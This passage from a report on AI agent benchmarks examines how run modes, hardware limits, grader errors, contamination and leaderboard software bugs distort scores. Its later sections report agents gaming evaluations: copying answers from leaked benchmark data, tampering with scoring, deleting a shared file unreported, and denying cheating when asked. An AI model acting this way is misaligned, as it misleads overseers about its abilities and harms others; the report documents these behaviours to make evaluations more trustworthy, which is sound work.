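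Differences can be much larger when a benchmark has several run modes. In tau2-bench's telecom tasks, a simulated customer has a problem such as a broken data connection. The agent can change the account, but the customer has to change settings on the phone. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) describes three modes. In the default mode, the agent has to diagnose the problem and guide the customer. In the no-user mode, it works alone. In the oracle-plan mode, it receives the full list of correct steps and only has to carry them out with the customer.

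In the results Huang analyzed, the success rate of OpenAI's o4-mini on these tasks ranges from 0.421 to 0.989, depending on the mode. Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, reports that success rates fell by up to 25 points when agents had to work with the customer instead of alone. Comparing the modes helps researchers see whether an agent struggles more with reasoning or with communication. But comparing one model's default score with another's oracle-plan score reveals almost nothing about which model is better.

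### Machines and internet access

The computer that runs the tasks can also affect the score. A benchmark usually gives each container a fixed amount of memory and processing power. If an agent briefly needs more memory than the limit allows, as it may when compiling a program or running a large set of tests, the system stops the container and the run fails.

Anthropic measured how resource limits affect agents' scores in *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals* (2026). According to ZenML's *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026), the company ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six different resource limits. Scores were 6 percentage points higher under the most generous limits than under the strictest (p < 0.01). This difference is often larger than the gap between the top entries on a leaderboard.

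Up to about three times the amount specified for each task, the extra resources mainly prevented crashes. The share of runs that failed because of the infrastructure fell from 5.8% to 2.1%, while the score rose by no more than chance could explain. Beyond that point, agents began to solve tasks they couldn't solve before. A generous limit therefore makes the test easier as well as more stable, and there is no single correct setting. *Infrastructure configuration affects agentic coding evals as much as model capability*, a summary of the work, advises readers to doubt differences of less than 3 points unless the maintainer has published the configuration.

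When one maintainer tests every system on the same machines, much of the hardware's effect is shared and doesn't change the order. On a leaderboard with self-submitted results, an entrant with larger machines can gain an advantage that the table doesn't show. Infrastructure problems can also change which tasks are counted. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified when it tested o3 and o4-mini. A system that passes 70% of those 477 tasks could score from 66.8% to 71.4% on the full set, depending on how many of the other 23 it passes.

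The Terminal-Bench team has since adopted Anthropic's method. For version 4.0, it ran the tasks with far more time, memory and processing power than they should need, then chose limits that didn't affect the results. The new version has fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0.

The same conditions can affect models differently. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software tasks, the coding software company Cursor restricted internet access and hid the projects' later history so that agents couldn't look up the official fixes. Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The order stayed the same, but Claude's lead grew from 12.4 points to 19.0.

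## Audits of tasks and graders

The comparisons so far have mostly treated the grader's verdicts as correct. But a grader can mark a failed run as a success (a false pass) or a successful run as a failure (a false fail). Several research groups have looked for both errors by checking runs by hand or by applying stronger tests.

### How grading errors can change the order

Let *p* be an agent's true success rate, *m* the share of its successful runs that the grader fails, and *f* the share of its failed runs that the grader passes. Then

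measured pass rate = *p* × (1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*) × *f*.

Suppose agent A truly succeeds in 60% of its runs and agent B in 57%:

| Agent | True success rate | False fails (*m*) | False passes (*f*) | Measured pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 5% | 5% | 59.0% |
| B, with the same error rates as A | 57% | 5% | 5% | 56.3% |
| B, with more false passes | 57% | 5% | 15% | 60.6% |

If the grader's error rates are the same for both agents, A's lead shrinks from 3 points to 2.7. B moves ahead if the grader passes more than about 11% of B's failures.

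A benchmark with many errors can still rank agents correctly if the errors affect all agents about equally. One with fewer errors may rank them wrongly if the errors favor some agents over others, which could easily happen. For example, one agent might often write repairs that handle only the tested case, while another gives correct answers in a format the grader doesn't recognize.

### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

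*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) sets out two conditions that an agent benchmark should meet. The first is task validity, which means that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability the task is meant to test. The second is outcome validity, which means that the grader gives a positive result if and only if the agent completed the task.

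They turned these conditions into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, drawing on published reports of flaws, a survey of 17 well-known benchmarks and their own experience. Some items concern the tasks, such as whether the agent can access the answers and whether a reference program can solve every task. Others concern the grader, such as whether its tests cover unusual inputs. A third group concerns reporting, such as whether the benchmark's makers give measures of statistical significance and compare scores with suitable baselines.

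The researchers applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and all ten fell short in reporting.

The best-known example from these audits is TAU-bench. In 38% of its airline tasks, the customer asks for something the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse, so the grader checks that the booking database is unchanged. But an agent that does nothing also passes this check. Although it can't look up a booking or read a rule, it scores 38%, ahead of an agent based on GPT-4o at 35%. An agent that prints the entire database scores slightly higher, at 40%, because a few more tasks only require certain text to appear somewhere in the reply.

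These are some of the other flaws they measured:

| Benchmark | Flaw | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer (freelance programming) | Agents can overwrite the hidden tests | An agent could score 100% without solving any task |
| KernelBench (code for graphics chips) | Tests vary the numbers in the input but not its shape or memory layout | Correctness overstated by about 31 points |
| WebArena (tasks on copies of websites) | The grader ignores irrelevant extra text and accepts some empty replies | Performance overstated by 1.4% to 5.2% |
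| OSWorld, Chrome browser tasks | Changes to live websites broke 13 of 46 tasks | One agent's score understated by 28 points |

Seven out of ten is a worrying figure, but it counts benchmarks with any flaw, however few tasks the flaw affects. It also doesn't show how often real entrants were ranked in the wrong order. No company would enter a do-nothing agent, and Zhu and colleagues showed that the SWE-Lancer loophole existed, not that any entrant had used it. The do-nothing score is still useful to readers of TAU-bench because it means that an agent scoring 50% on the airline tasks may have completed very few of the requests that required it to change a booking.

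The checklist is probably most valuable before a benchmark is released. The researchers used it on CVE-Bench, in which agents attack web applications. In one kind of attack, the agent must get a database to execute a SLEEP command, which makes the database pause. The grader only searched the database's log for the word "SLEEP", so an agent could pass by putting it anywhere in a query, even where the database would never execute it. This flaw overstated performance by 32.5%.

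### Weak tests in SWE-bench

The programmers behind SWE-bench's original repairs wrote the tests to check their own code, so a different, wrong repair may pass them.

One task was to make a function in Seaborn, a Python library for drawing charts, handle missing data. The function fits a curve to pairs of *x* and *y* values. The original test covers only pairs in which both values are missing. IBM's agent removed the missing values from *x* and *y* separately, and its code stops with an error if the resulting lists differ in length. The code passed the test, but it fails whenever a pair lacks just one value, which is common in real data.

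Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *UTBoost*, had GPT-4o write additional tests to find tasks whose existing tests accepted wrong repairs. When an agent's repair and the original programmers' repair behaved differently on a new test, two of the researchers examined both to decide whether the old tests were too weak. They found 26 tasks with inadequate tests among the 500 in SWE-bench Verified. Agents had passed these tasks 584 times, and 92 of those passes (15.7%) were for wrong repairs.

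They also found that the program that reads the test results sometimes mistook a line of description for the name of a test, so the grader looked for tests that didn't exist. Fixing this exposed 79 wrong passes. Together, the two corrections changed the rank of 24.4% of the entries on the Verified board and left Amazon's agent and one called devlo, previously first and second, in a tie.

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a later project with the same lead author, found far more. Its method first identifies the lines of code that a repair affects and writes tests for any that the existing tests never execute. A language model then writes deliberately wrong repairs that still pass every test, and the method adds new tests to catch them. This second stage finds cases where the tests execute the right code but don't check the result closely enough.

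The new tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of the 11,041 accepted repairs by the top thirty agents. At least one accepted repair failed in 251 of the 500 tasks. The leader, TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code, lost 83 of its 394 passes and fell from first place to fifth. The runner-up, Live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro, lost 60 of its 387 and moved into first. Unequal error rates reversed the order of these two agents, as they did for A and B in the example above.

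Stronger tests can create false fails, though. The researchers inspected all 500 tasks and found 53 whose new tests required details specific to the original repair. They corrected those tests before calculating the figures above. Excluding the 53 tasks still gives 1,683 rejected repairs, or 15.2%.

Some of the remaining rejections are also debatable. One task is to change how Django passes a password to a PostgreSQL database. The new test uses a password that isn't text, such as a whole number, and rejected 25 repairs that didn't convert the password to text first. The original programmers did convert it, and the function they were calling requires text. But the request, as the researchers summarize it, doesn't mention such passwords, so whether the 25 repairs are wrong depends on how strict the reviewer is. Most of the rejected repairs seem to have had more serious problems. In a sample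 of 100, the researchers attributed 47 rejections to faulty logic and 35 to incomplete fixes.

The audit is strong evidence that absolute scores on SWE-bench Verified are too high, but weaker evidence about which agent should rank first. The old and new rankings of the top thirty had a correlation of 0.82, so the order mostly survived, and corrections of this size reverse the order of closely ranked agents about as often as random deletions do. Using harder tasks doesn't solve the problem of inflated scores. On 150 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, where scores were much lower at the time, the stronger tests cut the average score by 16.5 points, compared with 14.6 on Verified.

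### False fails on computer-use tasks

Graders of web and desktop tasks often mark correct results as failures. They may check for one exact string, web address or file state when other results would satisfy the user equally well.

*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examined 150 runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures. Two language models reviewed every run, including its screenshots. Two groups of people then independently reviewed 104 of the runs, including all those on which the models had disagreed.

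| Benchmark | Failures examined | False fails | Broken tasks | Share of verdicts that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld (desktop) | 57 | 8 | 2 | 17.5% |
| WebArena (copies of websites) | 23 | 5 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena (websites with images) | 23 | 3 | 0 | 13.0% |
| WorkArena (business software) | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0.0% |
| AssistantBench (open web) | 23 | 0 | 5 | 21.7% |
| All | 150 | 16 | 7 | 15.3% |

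In one case, the grader wrongly failed a WebArena agent that had correctly listed the five posts recommending a single book. No agent could complete the broken tasks. One OSWorld task asks for the battery level of a virtual machine that has no battery. In an AssistantBench task about restaurants, one search engine returned an error and another required proof that the visitor was human.

The 95% interval for the overall share of wrong verdicts is 10.4% to 22.0%, and the samples for single benchmarks are too small to rank the graders. The cases were also difficult to judge. On the 104 runs that everyone reviewed, the share of wrong verdicts ranged from 7.7% according to one of the models to 20.2% according to one of the human groups. *VeriCUA* (2026) reports more recent evidence of grader errors. Its system, which checks an agent's work by exploring the software itself, passed 28 OSWorld runs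 that the official grader had failed. According to the paper, the official grader was wrong about roughly 18 of them.

At the average rate in this audit, 10.7% of an agent's failures would be false fails. An agent with an official score of 60% would then be missing about 4 points for tasks it had completed. Dong, Ma and colleagues looked only at failures, so they don't estimate false passes, which could offset some or all of this. They also don't report error rates for each agent, which are needed to correct a ranking.

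The share of wrong verdicts among failures probably grows as agents improve. A very strong agent solves nearly all the fair tasks, so most of its remaining failures may be on tasks that are broken or badly graded.

### Language models as judges

Many benchmarks use a language model to grade answers because it can recognize a correct answer in unfamiliar wording. AgentRewardBench includes verdicts from such judges and from experts on the same runs, so the two can be compared. Huang reanalyzed 1,302 of these runs by four web agents.

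According to the experts, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, succeeding in 33.9% of its runs, and GPT-4o came second with 32.8%. A judge based on GPT-4o-mini ranked GPT-4o first. This judge passed 18.0% of the runs that the experts had failed and overstated the success rate by 7.9 points. The benchmarks' own rule-based graders failed 42.3% of the runs that the experts had passed and understated the success rate by 8.6 points. Each kind of grader reversed the order of one of the six pairs of agents.

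This one swap is poor evidence of bias toward a related model, even though the judge and its top choice both come from OpenAI. The experts scored the two agents only 1.1 points apart, so a slight difference in error rates would have been enough to reverse their order.

Maintainers can use experts' verdicts on some of the runs to correct an automatic grader. Huang tested this for both graders by holding out each of the four agents in turn and fitting the correction to the other three. In all eight tests, the correction brought the estimates for the held-out agent closer to the experts' verdicts. This is encouraging for maintainers who can afford expert grading of only a sample, but four agents are too few to show that a correction would work for new kinds of systems.

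Models used as judges may be less reliable in specialized fields. *PHMForge* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark on the maintenance of industrial machines. Two experts rated 30 of its tasks for realism, difficulty and the correctness of the reference answer. Their agreement on the three qualities ranged from 0.74 to 0.82 on Krippendorff's α, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, α was 0.61. The model rated the tasks as more realistic and less difficult than the experts did. This is only indirect evidence about grading, because the experts and the model rated tasks, not agents' runs.

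A judging model can also work well as part of a more rigid grader. Gaia2, a benchmark from Meta, gives agents tasks in a simulated phone with apps for email, messages and calendars. *ARE* (2025), the paper on the software behind Gaia2, explains how the grader works. Each task's author records the actions that solve it, counting only those that change something, such as sending an email, so the agent may search and read as much as it likes. The grader first checks that the agent used the same action tools as the recorded solution, the same number of times. Ordinary code then compares details that must match exactly, such as which email the agent replied to. A language model judges only flexible details, such as whether two messages have the same meaning. Finally, the grader checks that the actions came in an acceptable order and on time.

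Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026), in *Gaia2*, compared this grader with a simpler one that gave the same language model all the actions and criteria at once. They used 450 runs that people had labeled by hand:

| Grader | Share of its passes that were correct (precision) | Share of successful runs that it passed (recall) |
|---|---|---|
| Judging model alone | 0.53 | 0.83 |
| Exact checks combined with a judging model | 0.99 | 0.95 |

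The reported figures imply that the judging model alone passed roughly a third of the failed runs, while the combined grader passed almost none. Both used the same model, so the improvement came from giving it smaller questions.

This design requires each task to have only one acceptable set of actions, so an agent that sends a message through the wrong app fails even if the message arrives. The labels recorded the verdict the grader was supposed to give, so the high scores show that the grader applies its rules accurately, but not that the rules accept everything a user would be happy with. The approach suits errands on a phone better than slide decks or legal memos, where there may be hundreds of good results.

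### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it on February 23, 2026. Over the previous six months, the best published score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from limitations in the models or flaws in the benchmark.

It audited the 138 tasks that its model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each one, and another team rechecked any problem they found. They judged 59.4% of the tasks to be seriously flawed:

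- In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct repair didn't need. One task asked for an improvement to a tool that draws diagrams of code. Its tests loaded a function by the name get_annotation, which the task never mentioned, so a repair that used any other name failed.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for behavior that the task hadn't asked for. The original programmers of one SymPy repair had fixed three faults at once. The task described only one of them, but the tests covered all three.
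- The other 5.1% had various other problems.

All of these tasks had passed the 2024 screening. A rigid test is hard to spot by reading it, but much easier once many good fixes have failed it.

The second reason for the retirement was contamination. The tasks and their solutions are public, and models train on public code. OpenAI had GPT-5 prompt GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns, varying its approach to draw out memorized details. All three models reproduced details of some tasks or their solutions. When given only a task's identifier, Gemini reproduced details of the task description and the exact code change, including the line numbers. GPT-5 had access to the solutions and could have revealed them in its prompts, so another model checked the strongest examples for leaks.

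Contamination makes the flawed tests a bigger problem, because a model that has memorized the original fix can supply details that the task left out. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required an option called edit_only. The model's written reasoning mentioned that Django had added this option around version 4.1, information that the task did not include.

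The later scores on Vals AI's leaderboard fit this explanation. The audit found about 82 flawed tasks, but Claude Opus 5 scored 97%, failing only 15 of the 500 tasks, so it must have passed at least about 67 of the flawed ones. The score doesn't show whether it remembered some of the solutions, guessed the missing details from the surrounding code, or passed tasks that the engineers had wrongly called unsolvable.

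None of this shows that the models were ranked in the wrong order. OpenAI found memorized tasks in models from all three companies but didn't report how many each had memorized, so nobody can tell from its statement which company gained the most. Epoch AI still lists the benchmark but labels it "Flawed".

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. Its tasks are longer, and no model could reproduce a complete solution under the same kind of questioning. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a second audit, in which an automatic filter flagged 286 of these tasks as suspicious. AI agents that could run the code then investigated the flagged tasks under a researcher's supervision, and five engineers separately reviewed each one. The agent review counted 200 broken tasks (27.4%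 of the 731), and the engineers counted 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated the true figure at about 30% and withdrew its recommendation about five months after making it.

Some of the broken tasks are too easy because their tests miss incomplete work. The engineers chose this as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks. Another 24.7% have other main problems, mostly rigid tests or missing instructions. If these 24.7% were impossible, no model could score above 75.3%, but the best had already reached 80.3%. At least some of them are therefore passable, as on SWE-bench Verified, again possibly because of memorization. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) reports that OpenAI, in its April 2026 announcement of GPT-5.5, acknowledged evidence of memorization in a footnote to the model's SWE-Bench Pro score.

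### Audit trails

Ganhotra doesn't expect the next benchmark to end this cycle, and proposes a rule for publishing scores, "no leaderboard without an audit trail". With each score, the maintainer would report how people reviewed the tasks and what they removed, which unstated details the tests require, what the maintainer did to prevent leaks, and how much uncertainty remains. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, the maintainer would publish a second score for that part.

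Companies' private benchmarks would have to meet the same standard. Private tasks are harder to leak, but outsiders can't check them. Ganhotra cites a score of 73.1% that OpenAI reported for GPT-5.5 on an internal programming test without disclosing what the test contained. Ganhotra also criticizes OpenAI for publishing the results of its SWE-Bench Pro audit without identifying the broken tasks. With a list of those tasks, anyone could recalculate the leaderboard without them.

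Audits are becoming cheaper. Yu, Cao and colleagues spent about $5 for each task whose tests they strengthened, compared with $80 for the earlier UTBoost method, and OpenAI says that current models make flaws much easier to find. Publishing a list of the details that hidden tests require is a more serious problem than cost, because the list would help any agent that could look it up and would sooner or later end up in training data. Maintainers could avoid this by writing the missing details into the tasks themselves, but old and new scores would then be hard to compare.

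Removing flawed tasks from a benchmark can also introduce bias. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified covered only tasks that o3 often failed. Removing the flawed tasks it found would raise o3's score more than the score of a model that failed flawed tasks outside the audit. A fair subset requires auditing all the tasks or a random sample.

*ProbeAgent* (2026) presents a new set of tasks for diagnosing agents' failures and reports a manual check of 20 of them, chosen at random. One task had a wrong answer, and 6 were defective in total, counting those with an ambiguous output format. The paper also classifies 940 recorded failures and attributes 3.1% of them to the test harness. Few benchmarks disclose this much, but the sample of tasks is small, so the true share of defective tasks could be anywhere from about 15% to 52%.

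## What saved run logs show

HAL, SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench all publish run logs, which show how an agent reached its result. Researchers who read them have found that some agents reached the right result in the wrong way, and that some leaderboards graded, priced or stored runs incorrectly.

### What agents did during their runs

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, read hundreds of logs and compared what they found with reports from organizations that test AI models for safety. They argue that a score alone can mislead in several ways:

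| Problem with the score | Example from the logs |
|---|---|
| Too high | Web-browsing agents found the benchmark's own dataset online and copied the answers |
| Too low | Installing some missing Python packages raised results on a cybersecurity test by 10% |
| Poor guide to real use | Pop-ups and tests for human visitors stop web agents, whatever their other skills |
| Silent about harm | Customer-service agents refunded or charged customers more than double the correct amount |

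In HAL's run logs, some web-browsing agents noted in their written reasoning that they had found "a benchmark for testing AI systems" before they copied from it. Another agent was supposed to reproduce a figure from a scientific paper by running the original code, but it read the result from an accompanying text file instead.

HAL's logs also exposed the leak in Few-Shot, the withdrawn TAU-bench Airline scaffold whose examples contained benchmark tasks. The leak didn't obviously help every model. On the 41 tasks that involve the booking database, GPT-4.1 scored 51% with Few-Shot and 29% with Tool-Calling, another scaffold written for the benchmark. But DeepSeek V3 scored lower with Few-Shot, at 22% compared with 38%. The scaffolds differ in other ways too, so these gaps don't measure the effect of the leak.

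Kirgis and colleagues and *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) both advise researchers to decide what they want to learn before they start reading logs. The purpose determines how much evidence they need. A few confirmed cases are enough to show that a coding agent sometimes deletes a database. Estimating how much cheating raises a score is harder, because researchers must know how often their method misses cheating and how often it flags runs that had none.

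### Reading the logs of TAU-bench Airline

Kirgis and colleagues tried their approach on 13 models' attempts at the 50 airline tasks. They started with tasks that almost every agent failed or that the stronger agents did relatively badly on, because a faulty answer key can cause correct runs to be marked as failures. They used two language models to review failed runs alongside the airline's policy and the answer key, and to judge whether the agent or the benchmark was at fault. They then checked each task by hand.

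Faults were found in 25 of the 50 airline tasks. In nine, the answer key included an action that the airline's policy forbade, such as cancelling a non-cancellable ticket. Eight others had ambiguous instructions, and the remaining eight had errors in the database, the tools or the grading.

The researchers scored agents by pass^5, the chance that an agent completes a task in all of five attempts. Removing the faulty tasks raised the average from 20.8% to 40.0%, which implies that agents averaged only about 1.6% on those tasks. Nearly all agents were therefore losing the same half of the marks, so removing the faulty tasks roughly doubles the scores but probably reorders only agents whose scores were already close.

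The corrected scores may still be wrong, because the search covered only failed runs and so could not find tasks that are too easy, such as those an agent passes by doing nothing. People also had to check the judging models' verdicts. The researchers agreed with GPT-5 on 23 of the 35 tasks it flagged, and with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 24 of 33. Between them the models missed very little, so they were useful for narrowing the search, but relying on their verdicts alone would have meant rejecting too many tasks. A team at Amazon had checked the same benchmark by hand, and its verdicts differed from the researchers' on 9 of the 50 tasks.

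The logs also revealed differences between agents with similar scores. In 13 of the 25 sound tasks, the simulated customer pushes the agent to break the airline's policy. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had about the same pass^5, but GPT-4 Turbo gave in roughly four times as often. Thirteen tasks is a small sample, but a difference that large would matter to an airline.

Kirgis and colleagues argue that outcomes alone are not enough, because a benchmark is supposed to predict how an agent will behave elsewhere. They accept that finding a shortcut shows a kind of ability. Their argument seems right for copied answers, since a new problem has no published answer to copy. They also argue that closely reading some existing logs can be cheaper than doing more runs, because a judging model reads each log only a few times, while the agent had to process its growing history at every step.

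### How cheating changes a ranking

A successful cheat is a false pass, so cheating can change the order only if some agents gain more from it than others. Suppose agent A honestly solves 60% of its runs and agent B 50%. If each passes 30% of its remaining runs by cheating, A still leads, by 72% to 65%. If A passes only 2% of its remaining runs that way and B still passes 30%, B leads by 65% to 60.8%.

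Cheating rates do differ this much between models, at least in tests designed to measure them. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the AI safety company Gray Swan, reports how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test as 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. An agent counts as cheating if it tampers with the scoring, reaches a goal in a way that defeats the goal's purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report it.

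OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, in 62.8%. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1% of runs and Grok 4.7 in 50.9%, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). The company behind a model only partly predicts how often it cheats, since Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%.

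Subtracting these cheating rates from leaderboard scores would not correct them, because Gray Swan chose scenarios that reveal cheating, and other benchmarks may offer fewer opportunities to cheat or none. For example, Gemini 3.8 Flash came first on CRM-Agent-Bench, a customer-software benchmark. Its record in Gray Swan's scenarios is a good reason to read its CRM-Agent-Bench logs, but it isn't evidence that the model cheated on that benchmark.

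*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) offers more direct evidence of distorted scores. The security company Dreadnode ran 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 logs. Without a warning against cheating, the average pass rate was 41.5%, but 37.1% of those passes involved cheating, so only 26.1% of runs passed without it. One model never cheated, while cheating raised some models' scores as much as fivefold, which can easily change the order of a leaderboard.

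The 26.1% is a lower limit on what the models could do, because a model that looked up an answer might also have been able to work it out. Each model attempted each task only once under each set of instructions, so the figures for individual models are rough. The overall cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5% under the strictest instructions against it, but four models cheated more when given a warning.

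Earlier audits had found much less cheating. Kouremetis cites a count by the US standards agency NIST, which found it in 0.3% of all run logs from the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench, and another study that found it in 3.4% of successful runs. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the second covers only successful runs. NIST also warns that its tool may have missed some cases, though people confirmed every case it reported. The logs came from older tests with varying sets of models.

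Reading an agent's log is a more reliable way to detect cheating than asking the agent. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, and *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated and most would not admit it. Cybersecurity exercises may be an extreme case, since success often means finding one short secret string that someone has already published. Cheating rates could be far lower on tasks without such a string.

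### Four errors in the leaderboards' own software

For *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Yangze Liu, who also co-wrote the study of coding scaffolds described earlier, used published logs to check two leaderboards, HAL and tau2-bench. Liu recalculated parts of both from their public files, without running any agent, and found four errors, all of which had produced believable numbers.

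The first error was in HAL's cost column. When a scaffold calls a model, the request passes through a general-purpose library and then through the model provider's software. HAL's logging tool recorded the same call at both layers, with the same token count, and HAL's code added the two together. Of the 134 runs with logs, 70 were listed at exactly double the correct cost and 46 at the correct cost. One airline entry with Claude Opus 4.1 was listed at $149.98, but the run cost $74.99.

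HAL doubled only some costs, which can change which system looks like the better buy. Doubling all of them would have kept the systems' relative costs the same. For example, if one system scores 50% for $100 and another scores 52% for $75, the second scores higher and costs less. But if the table lists the second at $150, a buyer with $100 to spend will choose the first. Recalculating the costs from HAL's token totals wouldn't help, because the same error doubled the tokens.

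The second error made a general-purpose scaffold look much worse than it was. HAL ran nine models on TAU-bench Airline with both the Tool-Calling scaffold and its own Generalist scaffold. On the 41 tasks that involve the database, the Generalist scored 13 points lower. But TAU-bench grades a run only if the agent transfers the customer to a human or the simulated customer replies with a stop signal. The Generalist often sends a closing message and exits. The simulated customer usually doesn't reply with the stop signal, so TAU-bench never grades the run, and HAL records it as a failure. TAU-bench graded 98% of Tool-Calling's runs but only 51% of the Generalist's.

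Liu replayed the agents' actions in a copy of the test environment and graded the missing runs by the benchmark's own rule. The Generalist's average rose from 30% to 43%, which closed the gap:

| Model | Tool-Calling | Generalist, as published | Generalist, all runs graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 49% | 52% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 37% | 50% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 31% | 10% | 24% |
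| DeepSeek V3 | 38% | 17% | 37% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 22% | 20% | 32% |
| GPT-4.1 | 29% | 20% | 27% |
| GPT-5 | 44% | 34% | 43% |
| o3 | 49% | 20% | 38% |
| o4-mini | 41% | 18% | 38% |

The Tool-Calling column includes the few runs that Liu had to grade, which changed its scores by at most 2.5 points. The Generalist still trails Tool-Calling with seven of the nine models, but mostly by margins too small to be meaningful with one or two attempts per task. Across 27 runs with the two scaffolds, 48 of the 351 possible pairs of runs switched order when everything was graded.

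Much of the Generalist's gain came from tasks that an agent can pass by leaving the database unchanged. Tool-Calling benefits from the same lenient rule, so the comparison is fair, but the gain overstates how many requests the Generalist handled. On tasks that do require a change, its score rose only from 28% to 33%. In all 23 runs that newly passed on those tasks, the agent had made the required change but HAL had recorded a failure.

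The third error affected the logs rather than the scores. TAU-bench's software keeps a list of every action it carries out. To grade a run, it resets the database and carries out the reference solution to get the correct end state. Those reference actions go onto the same list, and HAL saved the whole list as the agent's actions. Liu found these reference actions in 68% of 2,334 airline records. In 58 records, the agent had used no tools, but the record still contained the complete reference solution.

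Anyone who uses these records to study agents' behavior or train a model is partly using the grader's actions. Even Liu's first audit wrongly assumed that the extra actions always came at the end of a run. In 73 Generalist runs they appeared only in the middle, and Liu later published corrected figures.

The fourth error concerned re-grading. When the makers of tau2-bench change its grader, anyone can run the new version on old logs to keep the results comparable. Liu tried this on three groups of tasks:

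- For the banking tasks, the makers had announced that a fix would change scores. It reversed 4 of 136 pairs of entrants and moved Gemini 3 Flash from ninth place to a tie for fifth. The fix was correct, but it still changed the ranking.
- For the airline tasks, a new version had changed the criteria for 14 of the 50 tasks without a warning that old scores were no longer comparable. Re-grading changed 77 of 800 verdicts, moved scores by between −7 and +2.5 points, and reversed the order of GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.
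- For the telecom tasks, the software failed to recognize four files from runs in the no-user mode, where the agent works alone, because it looked for one particular agent name. It rebuilt the test without the controls for the customer's phone, so every action on the phone failed. Scores fell by 59 to 82 points, in one case from 99% to 17%. The software warned about individual calls but still printed a score.

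Liu reported the three HAL errors on September 3, 2026. HAL's maintainers reproduced all three within five weeks and added notes to the site. In the notes, they state that some costs are too high by uneven amounts and that the Generalist's airline scores are lower bounds, and they explain how to remove the grader's actions. The stored files and scores haven't changed. By November 3, the makers of tau2-bench had not replied to Liu's report, and an outside programmer's fix for the telecom problem was still waiting for approval.

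Liu thinks leaderboards are still useful as rough guides despite these errors, because none of the errors changes which generation of models comes out stronger. The 351 pairs support this, since about 86% kept their order even though half of the Generalist's grades had been missing. The errors matter much more to someone choosing between scaffolds or weighing cost against accuracy, which are the comparisons HAL was built for.

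Similar errors probably exist on other leaderboards, because the ones found here arose when sensible software was combined with software its programmers hadn't anticipated, and new scaffolds and graders appear every few weeks. But this is an inference from how the software works, and two leaderboards are too few to show how common such errors are.

### What scores leave out

Many projects don't publish enough for a reader to notice an error like the ungraded runs. *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) examined 50 popular code repositories for training and testing models. None reported its scores together with the number of runs that were skipped or failed for technical reasons. Most dropped such runs without a visible count, and others counted them as ordinary failures. If an agent completes 45 of 100 tasks and 10 runs crash, dropping the crashed runs gives a score of 50%, while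 counting them as failures gives 45%.

Whether a missing repair counts as a failure affected a comparison of two scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified. Using the same version of GPT-4o, SWE-agent submitted no repair for 50 of the 500 tasks, and Agentless submitted none for 4. Agentless leads by 15.6 points if missing repairs count as failures, and by 13.3 points if they are left out. A buyer would want the first figure, because a missing repair is no use to them. A researcher comparing the quality of the repairs could justify using the second.

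Masters and colleagues also rescored saved results under different rules, without changing anything the models had produced:

| Benchmark | What they varied | Largest change in score |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (short programs) | How the software extracts and runs the answer | 0.6 points |
| GPQA (science questions) | How the software extracts the answer | 1.0 point |
| BrowseComp (web research) | Fixed rules or a judging model | 4.2 points |
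| TAU-bench | Checking the final database or the actions taken | 16.9 points |
| MLE-bench | Which contest result counts as a pass | 20.9 points |

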